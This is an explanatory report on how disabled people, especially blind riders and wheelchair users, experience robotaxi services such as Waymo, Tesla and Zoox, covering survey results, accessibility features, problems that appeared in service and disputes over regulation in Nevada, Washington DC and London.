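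Researchers could use a lottery to separate the effect of riding from the effect of choosing to ride. Suppose they offer free rides to 500 randomly chosen residents and nothing to 500 others. In the first group 40% take a ride, compared with 5% in the second. Later, 31% of the first group and 24% of the second say they are comfortable with the vehicles. The researchers must compare the whole groups, including people who ignored the offer, because only the whole groups are alike. The offer raised the share of riders by 35 percentage points and the share of comfortable people by 7, so riding made about 7 ÷ 35 = 20% of the extra riders comfortable. A company could test an interface the same way by giving a randomly chosen half of its riders a different screen.

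Three in four people in the university survey wanted to be able to take manual control of an AV if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. A robotaxi company may have safety reasons to refuse, but it should not expect riders to stop wanting some control as they get used to the car.

### What disabled people said

*Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports the transport findings of an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 US adults, conducted between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or chronic health condition and 665 did not. About 21% of the whole sample were blind or had low vision, and 9% had a physical disability.

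People could answer the American Foundation for the Blind's survey for *The AI Quagmire* online, by video call or in American Sign Language. The sample was not a cross-section of disabled Americans, because the survey covered disabled people who used AI at least occasionally, and 72% of all respondents had a bachelor's degree or higher.

The survey asked everyone how important it was for companies to develop AVs:

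| Group | Extremely important | At least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people | 47% | 74% |
| Sighted people | 12% | 41% |
| All disabled people | 22% | 50% |
| Non-disabled people | 12% | 42% |
| Non-drivers | 37% | 66% |
| Drivers | 11% | 37% |

Blind and low-vision people account for nearly all of the difference between disabled and non-disabled respondents. If 47% of the roughly 364 blind and low-vision respondents chose "extremely important", only about 9% of the other disabled respondents can have done so. The most likely reason is that 83% of blind and low-vision respondents did not drive, compared with 9% of non-disabled people. Nearly everyone (98%) thought good public transport was at least somewhat important, so enthusiasm for AVs did not mean preferring them to buses.

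People can think AVs are important without intending to ride in one. Among respondents over 65, 57% thought AV development was at least somewhat important, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 25. But in the university survey, younger adults were more comfortable with AVs, and older people had hardly ever ridden in one. Older people may want AVs to be available when they stop driving, even if they don't want to ride in one now.

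Only 165 respondents had ridden in an AV. Of these, 114 said the ride was fully accessible to them, 38 said it was not, and 13 were unsure. Among blind and low-vision riders, 49% found it fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders.

The 49% is uncertain because it represents only 17 of 35 people. The usual formula for the standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.486 × 0.514/35), or about 0.084. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 32% to 65%. Wilson's formula, which is better suited to small groups, gives 33% to 64%. The same kind of calculation puts the gap between blind and sighted riders at about 8 to 44 points, so there is stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is exactly 26 points.

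These ranges account only for chance, not for who was able to ride. The 35 riders were roughly a tenth of the blind and low-vision respondents. They had a service within reach, could pay for it, and had managed to book and find a car, perhaps with help. The group excludes anyone who gave up because a screen reader could not read the app, so 49% probably overstates how accessible the services are to blind people in general.

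The 49% may also be a poor measure of either driverless or driver-supervised cars, because the rides probably included both. Riders most often named Waymo (56%) or a self-driving Tesla (41%), and some had used more than one brand. Tesla had barely begun a robotaxi service in 2025, so many of the Tesla rides were probably supervised by a driver. A blind passenger whose friend is at the wheel does not have to find the car alone or work out where it has stopped.

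A quarter of the sighted riders did not call their ride fully accessible either, perhaps because of long walks from the drop-off point or places the cars would not go. Riders judged the experience as a whole, so the percentages don't show designers which part to fix. The written comments are more useful. Blind riders most often mentioned trouble finding the vehicle, a lack of sounds to guide them, and unsafe or inaccurate pick-ups and drop-offs. Passengers in the laboratory studies reported similar problems.

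Price was a barrier for many riders. Only 36% could afford an AV ride whenever they wanted one, and 22% of disabled riders could not afford another ride, compared with 14% of non-disabled riders. People who cannot afford another ride might trust the car and find the app easy to use but never ride again.

Of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities, 9 (6%) had ridden in an AV, compared with about 10% of the other respondents. That difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.08), and the group includes people who can walk to a car and get in. Heydarian and colleagues' stronger reason for thinking that the vehicles keep people out is that current AVs generally have no ramp and no way for wheelchair users to secure themselves. One power wheelchair user who had tried a demonstration vehicle with a ramp pointed out that the vehicle also has to stop beside a kerb, because a ramp that drops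 to street level is dangerously steep.

Heydarian and colleagues urge designers to consult people who use wheelchairs and walkers early, especially those who cannot get into a current AV for an ordinary user test. Their survey included 150 people with physical disabilities who had never ridden in an AV, but only riders were asked about accessibility and improvements. Asking the 150 what had stopped them, with options such as price, no nearby service, no ramp or no interest, would have shown how many might ride if the vehicles were better.

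## Robotaxi services in use

Robotaxis now carry enough passengers to reveal problems that laboratory tests and surveys miss. By May 2026 Waymo was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, an article by a blind rider in Phoenix. Waymo has described how blind people tried its prototypes, so readers can follow one feature from research to product. Most of these accounts come from the company or its partners, who have reasons to present the work favourably.

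### From a car horn to a melody

A waiting electric car makes almost no sound, so a blind passenger can stand a few steps away without knowing it is there. Waymo's *Advocates Share What People Who Are Blind Want from Autonomous Driving Technology* describes a panel held when the company served only Phoenix. The heads of two organisations for blind people wanted passengers to be able to sound the car's horn from a distance. They also asked for braille inside the car, spoken updates, accessible places to stop, and a way to book without a smartphone.

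Waymo's entry in the US government's Inclusive Design Challenge, which reached the semi-finals, focused on helping riders find the car. According to Waymo, organisations including the National Federation of the Blind and San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind commented on its design plans and helped find testers. Kevin Malta, a product manager who helped lead the project, described the challenge as having "to put yourself in someone else's shoes". Critics of blindfold exercises object to that idea, but Waymo also had legally blind San Francisco residents try the prototypes.

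In August 2022 Waymo described the features it had built to help riders find their car. The app gave walking directions to the car, so riders did not have to use a separate map. These directions were too imprecise for the last few steps, so the team added a compass that showed the distance and direction to the car. The car also displayed two coloured letters that the rider had chosen, to help people with low vision or those facing a row of identical cars.

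Waymo says the horn was already a great help to blind riders trying to find their car, but riders were reluctant to use it because they did not want to attract attention or annoy people nearby. A horn is also not designed for finding things. Waymo added a high-pitched electric piano melody with bursts of bells, which it says people could hear and pick out from further away.

Waymo's *Accessibility features* explains that a rider taps "Find my car" in the current app for directions by picture, voice and vibration, and can then make the car play a melody or honk. The app gives similar directions to the pick-up point before the car arrives and to the destination after drop-off.

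Riders use these features. The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*, a New York Times story from May 2026, describes how Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder, could not find his car in San Francisco until he played the melody and followed it. The Phoenix rider likes the melody but finds the horn "a little more reliable", so keeping both was sensible.

Riders' reluctance to honk led Waymo to create a new sound, a clear case of iteration. But neither of Waymo's accounts of the work gives the number of testers, how many found the car, or how long they took. The university team behind the AVA app published these figures for its radio sensor, so its claims are easier to check. Waymo could ask 20 blind people who had never used the service to find a car using the horn and using the melody, in random order, and publish the times.

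Such a test would not show whether Waymo needed blind riders to come up with the melody, since a sound designer might also have guessed that people dislike honking near homes at night.

### Advice and who decides

Waymo later formalised its contacts with disability organisations as the Waymo Accessibility Network. The 13 founding members included the National Federation of the Blind, the United Spinal Association, the Epilepsy Foundation and Self-Help for the Elderly. Waymo promised to do user research and product testing with them.

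Amanda Ventura of Waymo's public affairs team explained how the company gathers feedback in Disability and Progress' *Waymo!* (2025), a radio interview. Members of its network advise on features in development, and Waymo also brings them features for comment. Individual riders can apply to become "trusted testers", who may get access to unfinished features, and anyone can send feedback through the app. All of this is consultative in Dharmansyah and colleagues' sense, because users inform decisions that the company makes. The announcement of the network did not offer members a share in those decisions.

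Waymo's service now includes some of what users wanted. A Waymo product manager credited research with "users with diverse abilities" for a setting that shortens the walk to and from the car, even if the trip takes longer. With this setting on, the car should stop on the rider's side of the street, although Waymo warns that riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has braille, which the panel had asked for. The request to book without a smartphone seems to have had less effect, since in 2025 Ventura knew only of iPhone and Android versions of the app.

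Riders can choose between full, standard and minimal spoken announcements, which fits laboratory findings that blind passengers differ in how much they want to hear. With announcements on, the car names the streets it turns into and explains some pauses, for example with "Waiting for intersection to clear". Deaf riders can read the announcements on the screens and text the support staff.

Other accessibility gaps have persisted. A sighted rider can move the pick-up or drop-off point by dragging a pin on the map. Ventura said in 2025 that this was not really an accessibility feature, and recommended typing the name of a particular shop instead of a shopping centre. In 2026 the Phoenix rider still could not adjust the point by himself. He also needed sighted help with the in-car touchscreen, and had to play music through a voice assistant that worked only sometimes. These problems remained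 even though he had had access to the company since 2016, when Waymo first invited him to try its cars.

In Austin, where the National Federation of the Blind held its 2026 convention, riders order a Waymo through Uber's app, which may lack some of the accessibility options in Waymo's own app.

Waymo has sponsored several of the federation's events. The Star reports that the company has given money to some of the organisations that advise it, and has used blind riders' stories in publicity meant to counter negative views of its cars. These ties are a reason for caution about partners' praise, but the partners' evidence still has value. The article in the federation's magazine thanks Waymo for its sponsorship, but also contains one of the most specific lists of Waymo's faults.

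Carol Tyson of the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) objects more broadly that companies pay for research and set up disability councils without making wheelchair-accessible vehicles a priority (Tyson, 2025, *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy at National Council on Disability*). Waymo's record partly supports this, since the changes that can be traced to users are mostly in the app, sounds and labels, which cost far less to alter than a car body.

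### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

Tesla has also begun to build accessibility into its vehicles. Moon (2026), in *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, reports that the company launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, in September 2026. According to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, Tesla has promoted the car's braille controls and its seats, which are close to wheelchair height to make transfers easier.

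A passenger who moves from a wheelchair to the car seat still has to put the wheelchair somewhere. The Autopian criticised Tesla for showing a wheelchair user in a promotional video for the car, because an ordinary taxi driver can at least help someone in and store the chair. A designer who tests only the seat can miss this problem, which a user travelling alone would find on the first attempt.

Amazon-owned Zoox designed its own vehicle. Passengers can reach help with an "emergency call" button overhead, on the screen or in the app, according to *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. A fixed overhead button might have helped the panicking researcher in Deng and He's study. The story does not explain how Zoox chose the overhead position, so users may have had no influence on it.

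Riders of Baidu's Apollo Go complained to Deng and He about long walks to fixed stops, much as American riders complain about drop-offs. Long walks therefore seem to be a problem for robotaxi services generally, and a better app can only partly solve it.

### Problems that appeared in service

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

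Emergency crews in Austin call unresponsive robotaxi passengers "sleepers". They recorded 99 sleeper calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. If the remote assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of sleeper calls end with a trip to hospital.

A taxi driver would shake the shoulder of a passenger who isn't moving. A robotaxi's remote assistant, with a camera and a loudspeaker, can see that someone isn't moving but can't always find out why. When the assistant can't rouse the passenger, calling 911 is a reasonable choice for the company, but it takes up the time of city crews who may be needed elsewhere.

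Small trials were unlikely to reveal the problem of passengers who won't wake up at the end of a ride. If this happened on one ride in 20,000, a trial of 1,000 rides would have only about a 5% chance of including a case, but a service with 500,000 rides a week would have about 25 a week. People in trials also tend to be awake, sober and aware that somebody is watching them.

Robotaxi companies had some warning about sleeping riders. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reports that San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office had complained to the state regulator about Cruise, which has since stopped operating. Cruise's staff had called 911 three times within a couple of months for riders who turned out to be asleep.

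Ventura described in 2025 how Waymo's support staff were already checking on people who had not left the car after five or six minutes. Bloomberg's July 2026 story reports no new way of waking passengers. A team could try a louder alarm, a vibrating seat, or a setting that lets riders name a friend for the company to call first. It would have to test these with deaf riders too, since a passenger who can't hear the assistant may appear unconscious.

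Emergency crews also use the interface. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stuck, and more than 60 had to be moved, including some that were blocking emergency crews. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that a 911 operator once waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Waymo says it has since changed some internal policies and trained more with emergency crews. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of a Phoenix suburb, wants all companies to adopt the same procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching a remote assistant, because firefighters can't research each model on the way to a call.

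Drop-offs far from the door have been harder to fix. The Phoenix rider has had to get out in alleys, beside dumpsters and across a busy street from his destination. Even with the setting for shorter walks, he has sometimes had to walk nearly a quarter of a mile. Another rider, quoted in the American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026), repeatedly had the same trouble and said, "No amount of feedback… seemed to change anything."

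The American Foundation for the Blind's *February 2026 Comments on NHTSA Safety Portfolio* (2026) describes a trade-off in where a robotaxi stops, between a spot that is easy to walk from and one where it is safe to open the door. The foundation suggests better kerb maps, changes to kerb rules, and cars that respond to a passenger's directions.

Waymo's walking directions reduce but do not eliminate the harm of a bad drop-off. The Phoenix rider, who teaches cane travel, says that completing the trip takes skill with a cane. Someone who lost their sight last year, or who can't walk a quarter of a mile, may not be able to complete it. By the definition of accessibility used here, the service is accessible to him on most trips but not to those riders.

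### Wheelchair users

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*, reports that no autonomous car built for wheelchairs was on the market in December 2026. The vehicles carrying passengers compare as follows:

| Vehicle | Features that may help some disabled people | What a wheelchair user finds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | Directions, melody and horn through the app | Cannot ride in the chair; Waymo offers or suggests a vehicle with a driver |
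| Waymo's Ojai | Lower step, sliding doors, braille | Cannot ride in the chair |
| Zoox | Overhead emergency button | Cannot ride in the chair |
| Tesla Model Y | Link to other transport services in the app | Cannot ride in the chair |
| Tesla Cybercab | Braille, seats near wheelchair height | Has to change seats and stow the chair |

Senator Tammy Duckworth's office points out in *Duckworth Pushes Tesla and Waymo to Ensure Autonomous Vehicles Are Safe* that Waymo's accessible vehicles have no automated way of securing a wheelchair. Another person has to fasten it, so even with a ramp, a wheelchair user could not use the service independently.

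The alternatives Waymo offers riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle vary by city. According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can request a human-driven accessible vehicle in the app, while riders in Phoenix have to contact support. For Las Vegas, the page lists phone numbers for three taxi companies. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi App Confirms Wheelchair-Accessible Rides Are Coming* (2025), Tesla's app similarly referred wheelchair users in Austin to the city's own service and a medical transport firm.

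These rides can get a passenger to an appointment, and the driver can help with boarding and straps, but the passenger does not get the privacy that many robotaxi riders value most. Ordinary ride-hailing is not a dependable fallback either. The US Justice Department sued Lyft in November 2026, accusing its drivers of routinely turning away people with wheelchairs and service animals (Moon, 2026, *DOJ lawsuit says Lyft routinely refuses service to passengers with disabilities*).

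#### The petition in Nevada

*As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) describes Kelsey Brickl, who cannot walk and whose powered wheelchair weighs 388 pounds. She cannot travel in an ordinary car, and could not get a ride from the Las Vegas airport to the city's main hotel district. On 26 August 2026, days after Nevada allowed Waymo to run 1,000 vehicles in the Las Vegas area, she asked the state to halt the launch.

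In *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports the activist's argument that Waymo had not arranged alternatives for disabled passengers. Waymo replied that it would comply with Nevada's requirements. The state's transport authority said it did not have to respond to petitions once it had made a decision, although Fitzgerald notes that state law allows people to ask for a reversal within 15 days.

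Fitzgerald says the law requires companies to provide an accessible vehicle on request, but the wording that LegalFix reproduces is weaker. It requires a company to let each passenger indicate whether they need an accessible autonomous vehicle and, if it has none, to direct them to an accessible alternative, "if available". Waymo's list of taxi numbers may satisfy that wording, but Brickl still has to find out whether any of the three companies has a suitable vehicle. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars were picking up passengers at the airport by 21 October.

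#### The hearing in Washington DC

When Washington DC's council held a hearing on a robotaxi bill on 13 July 2026, the city allowed only tests with a person in the car. Fischer and Reinstein (2026), in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, explain that the bill would let companies run up to 200 vehicles but bar them from charging for rides until 2028. Much of the hearing was about fees, safety and drivers' jobs. For disabled residents, the main issue was that the bill did not require vehicles to be wheelchair accessible.

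Blind people spoke in favour of the bill. Olivia Norman, who has a guide dog, said around half of Uber and Lyft drivers refused to take her. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind described her first ride in an autonomous car as freedom. Kagan-Kans also cites a survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73% of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips.

NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* reports that Washington requires taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets accessible but let Uber and Lyft in without such a rule. In 2025 taxis provided more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides, about 96% of the city's total. All other companies together provided the remaining 4%, roughly 7,000 rides, or 19 a day. Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair, says that most of the accessible Uber and Lyft rides she orders are cancelled.

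Waymo told the council it had found no electric vehicle that was fully wheelchair-accessible and met its technical needs. Jonathan Rogers, who runs the city's department for taxis and ride-hailing, replied that taxi firms are small businesses that do not build their cars either. Tesla said it was developing a purpose-built accessible vehicle, but Electrek's *Tesla says it's building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas* notes that the company gave no date or details. The council postponed its decision until the new year.

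#### Concerns in London

Transport for London (TfL) licensed Uber and the British company Wayve in early August 2026 on condition that a safety driver sat at the wheel. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports that Uber began with 15 cars on 3 September.

Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London told Giles that many disabled people rely on drivers to help them find the taxi, load luggage or use a ramp. Railway companies had already cut staff who gave such help, and Gaunt did not want the same to happen with taxis. Gaunt also called an end to drivers refusing guide dogs "an exciting prospect". The artist and programmer Joseph Wilk had visited driverless-car laboratories in Bristol and was surprised by how little thought had gone into getting a wheelchair into the vehicle.

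Wilk also said that cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. A driverless car has to recognise disabled pedestrians as well as carry disabled passengers. Disability Visibility Project's *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023) notes that one of Toyota's automated shuttles hit a visually impaired athlete at the Tokyo games in 2021.

Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University, argues that companies use disabled people to sell the technology, a practice Williams calls the "disability diversion", and that accessible public transport would help more. Williams accepts that some people would still need a taxi for the first or last part of a journey. A representative of the Royal National Institute of Blind People, speaking to TaxiPoint, asked the government and industry to work directly with blind people on the coming pilots, because the first and last few metres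 matter as much as the rest of the trip.

### What the law requires

American federal law forbids discrimination against disabled passengers but does not make every company run accessible cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) explains that the Act covers certain private transport operators and requires them to make reasonable accommodations for disabled passengers. The Justice Department, which sued Uber in September 2025, says the company must allow service animals and must carry and assist people with stowable wheelchairs.

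A robotaxi company meets the duty to accept service animals almost automatically, because there is no driver to refuse them. The duty to assist passengers is harder to meet without a driver. If a passenger can get onto the seat but can't lift their wheelchair into the boot, the company has to send someone or build a machine to do it. Brickl has a different problem, because her wheelchair can't be stowed at all.

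States and cities add their own rules, as Nevada does for robotaxis and Washington does for taxis. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for passenger services without a driver. When deciding whether to grant one, officials must consider whether the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design driverless services for older and disabled passengers. Permit holders must publish reports on what they do for these passengers. The Act does not require every vehicle to take a wheelchair. When Giles wrote, TfL had not yet published its guidance for permit applicants.

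The British rule is unusual because it treats pilots as a chance to learn about design. How much anyone learns will depend on what companies report. Figures on how many wheelchair users requested a ride, how many got one and how long they waited would give designers something to compare, but a statement such as "we consulted disability groups" would not help them.

### Whether to wait for accessible vehicles

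Both sides of the dispute want accessible robotaxis but disagree about what delaying the launch would achieve. Supporters of an early launch point out that blind people who are refused rides today would benefit immediately, that designing a wheelchair-accessible vehicle would take years, and that a delay would not in itself get one built.

Opponents think that a company already earning money from inaccessible cars has little reason to introduce accessible ones quickly. Washington's experience with Uber and Lyft supports this view, since the two companies had no quota and supplied very few accessible rides. Tyson adds that bus companies once wrongly claimed that wheelchair lifts were impossible or too expensive.

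The comparison with taxis is imperfect because a taxi firm can buy an accessible van and hire a driver to fasten the straps, while a robotaxi company needs equipment that no car on the market has. Fitzgerald notes that the batteries under the floor of electric cars get in the way of ramps. These are real obstacles for a company that adapts other firms' vehicles.

They do not fully excuse the industry. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch but left no way for wheelchairs to get in. Tesla builds its own cars, and Waymo developed the Ojai for ride-hailing with the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. All three companies had a chance to design for wheelchairs before production began, when changes to a door or floor are cheapest. The United Spinal Association has advised Waymo as a member of its network from the start and could have raised the issue.

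As a compromise, the American Foundation for the Blind proposed that Washington's council encourage robotaxis but require accessible apps, cabins and emergency exits, along with a growing number of accessible vehicles that would eventually be autonomous. A rising quota would let blind people ride soon while keeping pressure on the companies. The quota would work only if the city was willing to suspend a popular service that missed its target.

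### What service records leave out

Service records can show how many people ride, what they complain about and which failures keep happening, but even this information is often incomplete. Robotaxi companies do not publish figures on sleeping passengers, and the figures for Austin became public only because an emergency official reported them to the city council.

Records also can't show what a service would have been like if nobody had consulted users. Even if blind riders reached their cars faster after Waymo introduced the melody, the reason might be better positioning or riders' growing experience.

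Waymo, Zoox and Tesla use different vehicles in different cities and have published very different amounts about their design work, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of their interfaces. If blind riders preferred one service, the reason could be the driving, the price or the stopping places.

Trip logs and star ratings leave out people who can't ride. Nevada could count some of them, because its law requires companies to let each passenger indicate a need for an accessible vehicle. If the state also made companies publish the number of these requests and the outcome of each, regulators would see how many people in Las Vegas asked for a ride that no robotaxi could give them.
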